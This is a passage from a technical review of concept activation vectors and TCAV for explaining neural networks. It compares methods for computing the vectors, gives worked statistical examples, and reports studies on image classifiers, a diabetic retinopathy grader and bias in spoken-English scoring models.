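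### Vectors computed from averages

Pahde and colleagues avoid both problems by reversing the prediction. A classifier predicts the label from the activation, whereas their PatternCAV predicts each number of the activation from the label. With only two labels, the result is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{other}} .$$

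FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the average of all the examples together:

$$v_{\text{fast}}=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{all}} .$$

The average of all the examples lies on the line between the two group averages, so $v_{\text{fast}}$ and $v_{\text{pattern}}$ always point in the same direction, and findings about the direction of one apply to the other. With $n_c$ concept examples and $n_o$ others, $v_{\text{fast}}$ is $n_o/(n_c+n_o)$ times $v_{\text{pattern}}$, and the two are identical once scaled to length 1. In the stripes and lighting example, both approach $(1,0)$ as the number of photographs grows.

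Pahde and colleagues tested how well each kind of vector matches a concept by using concepts they could control. They inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated artificial birds whose parts they could swap. For each picture, they took the difference between the activations with and without the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, PatternCAV was closer to this direction than the normal of a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups of pictures. The SVM, however, was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the activations brought the classifier vectors closer to the true direction, but PatternCAV was still closer.

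This test favours PatternCAV, because the true direction is itself a difference of activations. It is still the right test for a user who wants to know what adding the concept to a picture does to the network.

### Reported speed and accuracy

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with an SVM on networks trained on ImageNet, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones for each vector. They repeated every computation with 30 different sets of random images. FastCAV was on average 46.4 times, and at most 63.6 times, as fast as the SVM. In the table, stability is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different random sets.

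| Network | Time, FastCAV / SVM | Accuracy, FastCAV / SVM | Stability, FastCAV / SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.4 s / 44.7 s | 95% / 93% | 0.80 / 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.1 s / 135.4 s | 89% / 87% | 0.82 / 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 5.5 s / 269.6 s | 90% / 93% | 0.83 / 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.1 s / 50.5 s | 82% / 81% | 0.79 / 0.41 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 6.1 s / 301.6 s | 89% / 88% | 0.68 / 0.22 |

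FastCAV's small lead in accuracy depends on which method it is compared with. Ridge regression, another way to fit a linear classifier, was more accurate than FastCAV on six of eight networks, by one to four percentage points, but took roughly 20 to 56 times as long.

These gaps are much smaller than the 11 points in the example with stripes and lighting, where the classifier was given the exact correlation. With hundreds of thousands of numbers, 120 photographs are too few to estimate the correlations well, and trying to estimate them can reduce accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the correlations explicitly, and it was less accurate than FastCAV on seven of the eight networks.

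FastCAV can still fail badly for a particular concept. In one layer of ViT-B/16, the SVM was 95% accurate and FastCAV 55%, barely better than guessing. Their accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases. Fitting a classifier is quick and will catch the failures, so it makes sense to fit one whenever FastCAV's accuracy looks poor.

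The stability figures don't show how the vector would change with other photographs of stripes, because only the random images changed between repetitions. When Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the concept examples by switching datasets, they got nearly unrelated vectors for the same concept.

The FastCAV and SVM vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network. This corresponds to angles of 26 to 36 degrees, not far below the 39 degrees in the example, though Schmalwasser and colleagues call the similarity high. Two vectors can detect a concept about equally well and still point in noticeably different directions.

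### When to use which vector

A user who wants to add "striped" to an explanatory model needs to know which inputs are striped, and a classifier is trained to predict this. Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend a classifier for concept bottleneck models built on an existing network. Such a model fits another linear formula to the concept scores, and that formula can compensate for a skewed direction.

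A difference of averages is better for moving an activation along the vector, or for measuring how the output would respond to such a move. TCAV and most methods that correct a network through its internal directions do one or the other. A difference of averages is also the practical choice for hundreds of concepts in many layers, where speed matters most.

A designer can compute both vectors, using the classifier to detect the concept and the difference of averages to represent its effect. Neither method removes an unwanted association from the examples. If most of the striped photographs show animals on grass, both vectors will partly represent grass.

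### How the vector varies with the sample

A different set of random photographs gives a slightly different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measure this variation by adding up the variances of all the numbers in the vector. They prove that, for a fixed set of concept examples, the total shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. For a difference of averages, it is

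$$\operatorname{Var}(v)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{other}})}{N},$$

where the numerator is the total variance of the random activations. Twice as many random examples halve the variance, though halving the typical error takes four times as many. The proof for logistic regression assumes, among other things, that the random activations surround the average concept activation on all sides and that the vector settles on a limit as $N$ grows.

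Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rule with 10 to 300 random examples on photographs, film reviews, a table of incomes, and models that combine images with text, and the variance fell roughly as $1/N$ in every case. On the income data, the difference of averages varied least for a given computing time. They recommend this method, with as many random examples as the budget allows, to anyone who needs a stable direction. The amount of variation depends on the layer and the software settings, so the number of examples that is enough for one network may not be enough for another. TCAV scores can keep fluctuating after the vector has stabilized, so they need different advice.

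The rule covers only the random examples. If the user's striped photographs are also treated as a sample from those she might have chosen, as in Schnoor and colleagues' analysis, they add their own variance, which shrinks as their number $n$ grows. Suppose the total variance of the activations is 1 in each group. With 30 striped and 30 random photographs, the variance of the vector is $1/30+1/30=0.067$. With 300 random ones it is 0.037, and adding more random photographs can't bring it below 0.033. Thirty more striped photographs would lower it from 0.037 to 0.020. Once the random examples clearly outnumber the others, finding more examples of the concept is a better use of the user's time.

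### Concepts that no single direction captures

Some concepts have examples in several separate parts of the activation space. Suppose narrow stripes give activations near $(2,0)$, wide stripes near $(-2,0)$, and photographs without stripes near $(0,0)$. The average striped activation is then also near $(0,0)$, so the difference of averages is close to zero. A linear classifier does little better, since no straight line separates both kinds of stripes from the photographs without stripes.

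*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) represents such a concept by a region. The method fits a kernel SVM, a classifier that compares a new activation with the examples and can draw a curved boundary. A simplified version scores an activation by adding its closeness to each striped example and subtracting its closeness to each of the others, where closeness is $\exp(-d^2/2)$ for a distance $d$. With one example at each of the three points, an activation at $(2,0)$ scores +0.86 and one at $(0,0)$ scores −0.73. The region contains every activation with a positive score, which here includes both kinds of stripes.

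Crabbé and van der Schaar report that regions capture the spread of concepts in the activations better than vectors on several datasets, and that the resulting explanations agree better with human annotations. Only the first result bears directly on the network, because an explanation can match what people expect of a class even when the network relies on something else. Regions also take longer to compute. Wenkmann and Garreau found that computation time grows with the square of the number of random examples for regions, but in proportion to that number for vectors.

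A region also has no single direction for moving an activation. In the example, more stripes means moving right for some photographs and left for others. The designer should therefore try a vector first, and fit a region only if the vector's held-out accuracy is poor. If the region is much more accurate on the same photographs, the network represents the concept, but not along one line. Splitting the examples into "narrow stripes" and "wide stripes" may then give two usable vectors, which would add two terms to the explanation instead of one.

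## Testing whether the model uses the concept

If a concept activation vector for "striped" classifies new photographs accurately, the layer encodes stripes, meaning that a linear classifier can recover them from the activation. But the network's answer may not depend on stripes, because later layers may not use that information. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one that rises with stripes and one that rises with hooves, and the logit for "zebra" is three times the second number. A classifier can detect stripes from the first number, but changing that number doesn't change the logit.

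To test whether the model's output depends on a concept, one has to change the activation and measure how the output changes. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) does this with an extremely small change.

### The directional derivative

Let $a$ be the activation for a photograph $x$, let $v$ be the concept activation vector scaled to length 1, and let $h_k(a)$ be the logit for class $k$ that the remaining layers compute from $a$. Adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of $v$ to the activation changes the logit to

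$$h_k(a+\varepsilon v)=h_k(a)+\varepsilon\,\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v+\text{terms that shrink faster than }\varepsilon ,$$

where $\nabla h_k(a)$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation. Subtracting $h_k(a)$, dividing by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero leaves

$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(a+\varepsilon v)-h_k(a)}{\varepsilon}=\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v .$$

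Kim and colleagues call this directional derivative the conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ for that photograph. If the gradient is $(0.5,-0.2)$ and the vector is $(0.6,0.8)$, the sensitivity is $0.30-0.16=0.14$, so a step of length 0.1 along the vector raises the logit by about 0.014. In the zebra example, the gradient is $(0,3)$ and the vector for stripes is $(1,0)$, so the sensitivity is zero.

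The calculation doesn't change the network's weights, but it requires access to them, so it won't work on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

### The TCAV score

The TCAV score summarises the sensitivities for a whole class. It is the share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_k=\frac{\text{number of inputs }x\text{ in class }k\text{ with }S_k(x)>0}{\text{number of inputs in class }k}.$$

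Suppose five zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.02, −0.01 and 0.50 to "striped". Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.80.

A score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the logit for almost every input, and a score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues chose a share because it is easy to interpret, and they note that other summaries could take the size of the sensitivities into account. The share ignores size, so a class whose sensitivities are all 0.001 scores 1.0, the same as a class whose sensitivities are all 5. Zeros count with the negatives, as Schnoor and colleagues point out, so a concept that the network ignores completely scores 0, as if it always lowered the logit. A designer should look at the sensitivities themselves before interpreting a very low score.

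The score also depends on the choice of layer. If the layer feeds straight into the logits through fixed weights, the gradient is the same for every input, so all the sensitivities are equal and the score can only be 0 or 1.

### Testing the score against repeated random samples

Even a vector computed from a meaningless set of pictures yields a score, so Kim and colleagues recompute the vector many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random examples each time. A meaningful concept should give similar scores across the runs. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, given the spread of the scores. To account for testing two hypotheses, they lower the significance threshold from 5% to 2.5%.

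For example, suppose ten runs give an average score of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The test statistic is

$$t=\frac{0.62-0.50}{0.15/\sqrt{10}}=2.5,$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 3% if the true average were 0.5, so the concept narrowly fails. With 500 runs and the same average and spread, $t$ is about 18 and the concept passes easily. An average of only 0.52 would also pass with 500 runs, since $t$ would be 3. Passing the test therefore means that the average score differs from 0.5, and the difference may be too small to matter.

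In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image network, "dotted" received a high score for zebras. The test removed it, and "striped" came out as the most important concept with all the vectors that passed in that layer. The test can't detect a badly chosen set of concept examples, because every run uses the same examples.

### Captions of varying reliability

Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores reflect what a network relies on by training networks where they could check this. They wrote a caption on each of their photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the data, the caption always named the right class. In others, they replaced it with a random word at a set rate, such as 30% of the time. They trained four networks, each at a different rate.

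A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the object. They then computed one vector from photographs of each class and another from captions, after shuffling the pixels around them.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks varied in how much they relied on each. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy on photographs without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score for the cucumber itself.

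The cucumber result is the more convincing of the two. A vector computed from photographs of cabs is close to a vector for the class "cab", so we would expect a step along it to raise the logit for "cab". Such an overlap can't easily explain why the cucumber scores changed with the networks' behaviour. However, the comparison covers four networks and two classes, and the agreement consists of similar curves on a chart.

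### What people learned from saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects the output. Kim and colleagues asked 50 people recruited online to judge from such maps whether a network relied on the object or the caption. Each person worked with either the network trained with fully reliable captions or the one trained with fully random captions. They did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the object and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence.

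People using the maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other kind did not.

The study is good evidence against using saliency maps to answer this question, but weaker evidence for TCAV, because no participant saw TCAV scores. People might do better with a single number per concept, but they might also misread it, for example by taking a score of 0.8 to mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

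### A doctor's objection to one sign

Kim and colleagues also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as tiny aneurysms or scars from laser treatment, and different signs matter for different grades.

For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores, and a sign they do not use had a low one. For grade 1, HMA, a type of aneurysm, had a fairly high score, although it indicates a more severe grade. The model also often gave grade 2 to patients who had grade 1. The doctor who reviewed these results said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for grade 1.

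Her wish is the kind of correction a user might make to an explanation, but TCAV only measures sensitivity and cannot change it. The score may also not identify the right thing to change, because it concerns only the logit for grade 1, while the model's choice depends on how that logit compares with the others. If a step towards HMA raises the logit for grade 1 by 0.1 and the logit for grade 2 by 0.3, both grades can have a TCAV score of 1, even though the step favours grade 2. To explain the confusion between the two grades, a designer should compute the sensitivity of the difference between their logits.

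### Why the score can stay unstable

Two of the five zebra photographs have sensitivities close to zero. If a new batch of random photographs changes the vector slightly and lowers every sensitivity by 0.03, only one value changes sign, but the TCAV score falls from 0.80 to 0.60.

More examples make the vector more stable, as the previous section described, but they don't necessarily do the same for the score. Schnoor and colleagues explain why with a simple model. For one input, they treat the sensitivity computed from $N$ examples as normally distributed around a true value $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it comes out positive is

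$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the concept has no influence, $\mu$ is zero and the probability is 50% for any $N$. If $\mu$ is small but not zero, more examples do help, though slowly. With $\mu=0.05$ and $\sigma=1$, the sign comes out positive 69% of the time with 100 examples, 84% with 400 and 99% with 2,500.

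The problem remains after averaging over a class, because all inputs in the class share one vector and a new vector can flip the signs of many sensitivities at once. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as they added random examples. They attribute this to inputs with sensitivities near zero.

### The smooth score

Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, which replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

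$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\bigl(\alpha\,S_k(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1 and a strongly negative one as almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. With $\alpha=10$, the zebra photographs give these values:

| Sensitivity | Counts as (standard) | Counts as (smooth) | After the shift | Counts as (standard) | Counts as (smooth) |
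|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.46 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.81** | | **0.60** | **0.76** |

The smooth score falls by 0.05 where the standard score falls by 0.20.

The value of $\alpha$ determines how gradual the count is. A very large $\alpha$ reproduces the standard score, and an $\alpha$ near zero makes every score about 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues recommend dividing each sensitivity by its own standard error, estimated from how much the vector and the gradient vary for that input. Each term is then the probability that the concept's true influence on that input is positive, assuming no prior opinion about it. In the table, $\alpha=10$ corresponds to a standard error of 0.1, so a sensitivity of 0.02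 means a 58% chance of a positive influence.

This calibrated version reduces the instability but does not remove it. For a concept with no influence, their analysis implies that the calibrated value for one input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the user collects. Its variance is therefore 1/12, a third of the 1/4 for the standard count. With a fixed $\alpha$ instead, the value settles at 0.5 as the examples accumulate, but it can no longer be interpreted as a probability.

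### One vector or many

The older remedy for an unstable score is to split the examples into several groups, compute a vector and a score from each group, and report the average score. Schnoor and colleagues call this Multi-TCAV and advise against it because each vector is computed from fewer examples and is therefore noisier, which pulls the average towards 0.5.

Their formulas give the following results for one input with a true sensitivity of 0.05, when 400 examples give a standard error of 0.05 and 100 examples give 0.10:

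| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one vector from 400 examples | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Multi-TCAV, four vectors from 100 examples each | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Smooth, $\alpha$ chosen to match Multi-TCAV | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Smooth, calibrated $\alpha$ | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The third method has the same average as Multi-TCAV but varies less, and it computes one vector instead of Multi-TCAV's four. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under the model's assumptions, the method's variance is never larger than Multi-TCAV's, including for the score of a whole class.

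For the standard score, the only one they consider, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over several runs with a modest number of random examples each, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to one over the number of runs. This is compatible with the advice to use one vector, which concerns the smooth score. Wenkmann and Garreau also split only the random examples and reuse the same concept examples in every run, whereas Schnoor and colleagues split both. Someone whose software offers only the standard score should therefore average over runs, and someone who can compute the smooth score should put all the examples into one vector.

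Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn vectors in each setting. The smooth score matched to Multi-TCAV had nearly the same average as Multi-TCAV and a lower variance, while the standard score varied most. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so a user who only wants to know which concept matters most gains little from smoothing.

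They also compared two ways of computing a reference vector from many more photographs. One pooled all the birds, and the other gave each species equal weight, so that the vector for an attribute common in one species would not represent the species instead. The resulting scores sometimes differed considerably. Smoothing makes a score less sensitive to the sample but cannot correct a vector that points in the wrong direction.

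### Why a derivative is not a causal effect

A user who asks whether stripes matter to a network usually wants to know what would happen if an animal had no stripes. A directional derivative measures only how fast the output changes over an extremely small step inside one layer. It can therefore give a different answer, even when the vector represents only stripes. Suppose the amount of stripes in an activation is $u$ and the logit is $\max(0,u-0.5)$, a shape that is common inside neural networks. For a photograph without stripes, $u$ is 0 and the derivative is 0, but adding stripes until $u$ reaches 1 raises the logit by 0.5.

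A vector can also represent something besides its concept. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of street photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. A network may recognise bicycles without using cars as evidence, yet a method based on correlations may find that cars matter to its predictions.

Their causal concept effect compares the network's average output when someone puts the concept into every image with its average output when someone takes it out, leaving everything else as it was:

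$$\text{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)].$$

Here $f(I)$ is the output for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means setting the concept to "present". Setting the concept differs from comparing images that already have it with images that don't. In one of their datasets, each image shows a single red or green bar, and the network has to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. In this dataset, 90% of the vertical bars and 10% of the horizontal bars are green. A perfect network that ignores colour therefore answers "vertical" for 90% of green bars and 10% of red ones, a difference of 0.8. Recolouring the bars changes none of its answers, so the causal effect of colour is 0.

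Goyal and colleagues trained a network on these bars and confirmed, by recolouring them, that it ignored colour. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0, which they suspect was due to the correlation between colour and class.

They repeated the comparison with weaker and stronger correlations between colour and class, and with photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object:

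| Images | Concept in each class | True effect | Estimated effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Bars, colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of concepts. That is too harsh for most of these rows, because a TCAV score measures the share of inputs whose output the concept raises, not the size of the effect. A concept that raises every output slightly should score 1.0. TCAV does fail on the bars whose colour has no effect, where scores of 0.76 and 1.0 would lead a user to object to something the network doesn't do.

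The researchers know the true effects only because they could recolour the bars and remove the object. For other images, they train a generative model, a network that produces images, on the classifier's training data. It generates pairs of images that should differ only in the concept, and the average difference between the classifier's outputs is the estimated effect. This works even for a classifier that is available only as an online service. But the generative model can learn the same correlations as the classifier, and produce a car whenever a bicycle is requested. The estimate also depends on how the pairs are generated. A variant that starts from a real image and generates its counterpart estimated the effect of the bars at 0.30, when the true effect was 0.58.

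Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on the generative model. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a randomly assigned label should have none. On coloured handwritten digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, where the most they could expect was about 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check is a reason to reject the estimate, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong.

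A user who can edit images can test whether a network uses stripes without a generative model. They can paint over the stripes in a few dozen zebra photographs and compare the network's outputs before and after, provided that the painting does not disturb the network in some other way. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test to judge TCAV, removing the captions from their photographs.

### An application to speaking tests

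Labs and examiners now look for bias by distinguishing what a model encodes from what it uses. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examines two neural networks that mark spoken English tests on a scale from 0 to 6. One, based on the language model BERT, reads a transcript of the answers. The other, based on the speech model Whisper, also receives the audio. The marks should depend on how well a person speaks English, not on gender, age or first language.

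The researchers computed vectors from 1,657 test takers, for example with Dutch speakers as positives and everyone else as negatives. Because the model outputs a mark rather than a class, they measured sensitivity by the cosine similarity between the vector and the gradient of the mark. A similarity of 0 means a small step towards the concept leaves the mark unchanged, and a positive similarity means the step raises it. They report one minus the similarity, so 1 means no sensitivity.

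In one layer of the Whisper model, classifiers recovered gender with 85% accuracy and Dutch as a first language with 88.5%, averaged over the two groups. The similarities to the gradient were only −0.02 and 0.04. Labroo and colleagues conclude that the model encodes far more about the speakers than BERT does but hardly uses this information. The accuracies may be too high, since the classifiers were tested on the same speakers they were trained on, and this layer has more numbers per speaker (2,048) than there are speakers (1,657).

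In BERT, by contrast, the similarity for Dutch rose from 0.09 in the first of two layers to 0.48 in the second, which Labroo and colleagues read as growing sensitivity. The rise could also be due to the layers' different sizes. Two random directions in a layer of $d$ numbers typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt d$ in magnitude, which is 0.04 for the first layer, with 600 numbers, and 0.22 for the second, with 20. The similarity for Dutch is about twice this chance value in both layers. The −0.11 they found for women in the second layer is smaller in magnitude than the chance value, so it is no clear sign of bias, especially as the classifier behind that vector was only 52% accurate.

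Labroo and colleagues also computed vectors with sparse autoencoders, hoping for cleaner directions. The concepts became easier to recover, but the measured sensitivity shrank, and the similarity for Dutch in BERT's second layer fell from 0.48 to 0.08. An auditor who used only sparse autoencoders might have missed the effect.

Even a reliable similarity for Dutch would not prove bias. The Dutch speakers' marks averaged 0.82 points above everyone else's, so the vector for "Dutch" may partly represent good English, which should raise the mark. Recomputing the vector from Dutch speakers and other speakers who got the same marks from human examiners would remove much of that overlap.

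## When a concept vector does not mean what its label says

A vector labelled "horse" can be accurate on held-out pictures and still respond mostly to fields and fences. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) showed that this accuracy can do little to guarantee that a vector represents the concept in its label.

Researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise horses from the activations of ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 more pictures without horses that the classifier wrongly labelled "horse", and trained a second classifier to tell these mistakes from ordinary pictures without horses. The second classifier's training set therefore contained no horses. They repeated this for 148 kinds of object. On new pictures, the ordinary classifiers were 81% accurate on average, and those trained on mistakes were 74% accurate.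 The two classifiers' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

The comparison probably overstates the problem, because the first classifier chose the second one's examples and passed on some of what it had learned from real horses. Still, a vector can reach 74% by responding to things that often appear with the concept rather than to the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose judging vectors by their accuracy on hard cases, overlap with the concept's outline, and robustness to altered pictures. A designer can start by looking at the pictures the classifier got wrong. If most of them show fields, the negative examples need more fields without horses.

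### Pictures with known rules

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three more specific faults. Vectors for one concept can have different effects in different layers, a vector can carry a second concept, and a vector can encode where in the picture the concept appears. For each fault, they stated the null hypothesis that it does not occur and looked for evidence against it.

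It is hard to know which concepts a network ought to use on ordinary photographs. To address this, a program called Elements draws pictures according to fixed rules. Each picture contains four objects, and the program controls their colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures. Each combination of two or three of these concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", is a class, and one picture can belong to several classes.

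A network can be accurate on all these classes only if it handles colour, shape and texture correctly. A small convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy on new pictures, so an explanation that contradicts the rules is probably wrong about the network.

### One concept in two layers

Let $f$ be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. A vector $v_1$ in the earlier layer is consistent with a vector $v_2$ in the later one if, for every activation $a$,

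$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2 .$$

This is possible if $f$ is linear, but neural networks also contain steps such as $\max(0,a)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If $v_1$ adds 1, the output rises by 1 when $a$ is 2, by 0.5 when $a$ is −0.5, and not at all when $a$ is −3. No single $v_2$ matches all three. Nicolson and colleagues prove that if $f$ is smooth, consistent vectors exist only when $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period $v_1$. A trained network is unlikely to have this form.

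They also searched for a consistent pair directly. For "striped" in ResNet-50, they adjusted the later layer's vector to match the earlier layer's as closely as possible, but an error remained. The error was larger for the ordinary "striped" vector, and larger still for vectors computed from random pictures. They therefore rejected the null hypothesis that vectors are consistent across layers.

Exact equality is unlikely in a neural network, but a mismatch between layers matters to a user when it changes the explanation, as it sometimes does. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. In ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no influence in earlier ones.

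To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues took the share $p$ of layers in which a concept's TCAV score exceeds the average for random vectors, and computed $|2(p-0.5)|$. The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if six of eight are above the average, and 0 if they split evenly. This measure averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet-50. But 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ResNet-50 results were 0.5 or lower, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers were on the opposite side of the random average from the rest.

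Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. When they generated images to match the vector for "car", the images for early layers contained box-like shapes, and those for later layers contained recognisable parts of cars. They recommend computing vectors in several layers. *GCAV* (2025) proposes a single global vector, which makes the scores vary much less between layers. This removes the need to choose a layer, but if layers do represent different aspects of the concept, the steadier scores may hide real differences between them.

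### A second concept in the same vector

To test whether a vector represents only the concept in its label, Nicolson and colleagues made three versions of Elements. In one, colour and shape are unrelated. In another, triangles can have any colour, but only triangles can be red. In the last, every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle. They trained a network on each version and compared the vectors for "red" and "triangle".

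The "red" and "triangle" vectors showed no positive association in the network trained on images where colour and shape were unrelated, and a small one where only triangles could be red. Where red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as two "red" vectors computed with different random negative examples, and no choice of examples from the training data could separate the two concepts.

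Such an entangled vector can mislead a user even when the association is weak. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles. In a network trained on pictures where colour and shape were unrelated, only those two concepts had high TCAV scores in several layers. In a second network, trained on pictures where only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles.

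Their argument shows that the network can classify the objects correctly without using red, but the network may still use it. In this version every striped red object is a triangle, so a network that used red as extra evidence would also make no mistakes. Testing the network on a striped red square, which never appears in the training data, would show whether it uses red.

Concepts that exclude each other can be entangled too. In the simpler versions of Elements, which have three colours, the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so a step along it means less blue and less green as well as more red. The effect was weaker with six colours. On photographs, the vectors most similar to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge examples showed a hedge beside a path or road, so better examples might have avoided part of that overlap.

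Entanglement shows up as an unexpected value in a table of cosine similarities between concept vectors. Before computing the table, a designer should write down which concepts they expect to be similar, unrelated or opposed, because almost any pattern looks reasonable afterwards.

### Where in the picture the concept appears

In a convolutional network, a concept vector can be arranged in the same grid as the activations behind it. Nicolson and colleagues take the numbers of the vector at each position and compute their length, which they call the spatial norm:

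$$\text{norm at position }(i,j)=\sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{ijd}^2}.$$

Suppose the grid has only a left and a right position with two numbers each, and the vector is $(0.6,-0.8)$ on the left and $(0,0)$ on the right. The norms are 1 and 0, so nothing on the right half of the grid can affect the TCAV score. Averaging the numbers at each position would hide this, because the left average is −0.1, close to the right average of 0.

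When the striped objects in the examples appeared on only one side, left or right, the norms were highest on that side. Greying out the middle or the edges of photographs had a similar effect. These results are evidence that concept vectors can depend on position.

A user may want a concept vector to depend on where the concept appears in the image. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for "stripes on the left" had high TCAV scores, while those for "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random vectors. This difference correctly indicates that the network's answer depends on where the stripes are.

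At other times, a vector depends on position only because of the sample used to compute it. Single vectors for "striped" in ResNet-50 had spatial norms that varied in patches, and the patches changed with each new set of random negatives. When averaged over many vectors, the norms were nearly uniform. A designer who computes only one vector may therefore show the user a vector labelled "striped" that represents stripes mostly near the top. Flipping the examples at random makes this less likely, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifiers designed to ignore position generally gave vectors closer to the intended concept. Spatial norms don't work for vision transformers, but in a preliminary test Nicolson and colleagues found that position also affected their TCAV scores, though less.

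### The choice of negatives in a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then checked the kind of concept vector that an earlier project had used for a skin-cancer model that users corrected. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, and it reached an AUC of 0.91. Experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels), in a separate set of photographs. The researchers labelled three possible confounders themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

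The classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the negatives were random photographs. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were photographs that the experts had labelled as lacking the feature. But Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random negatives did better with chest X-rays, so a designer has to try both.

Using the "absent" photographs as negatives improved accuracy, but it also produced a positive similarity between the vectors for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", which one would expect to point away from each other. Their similarity was 0.11, while "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of zero or less with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

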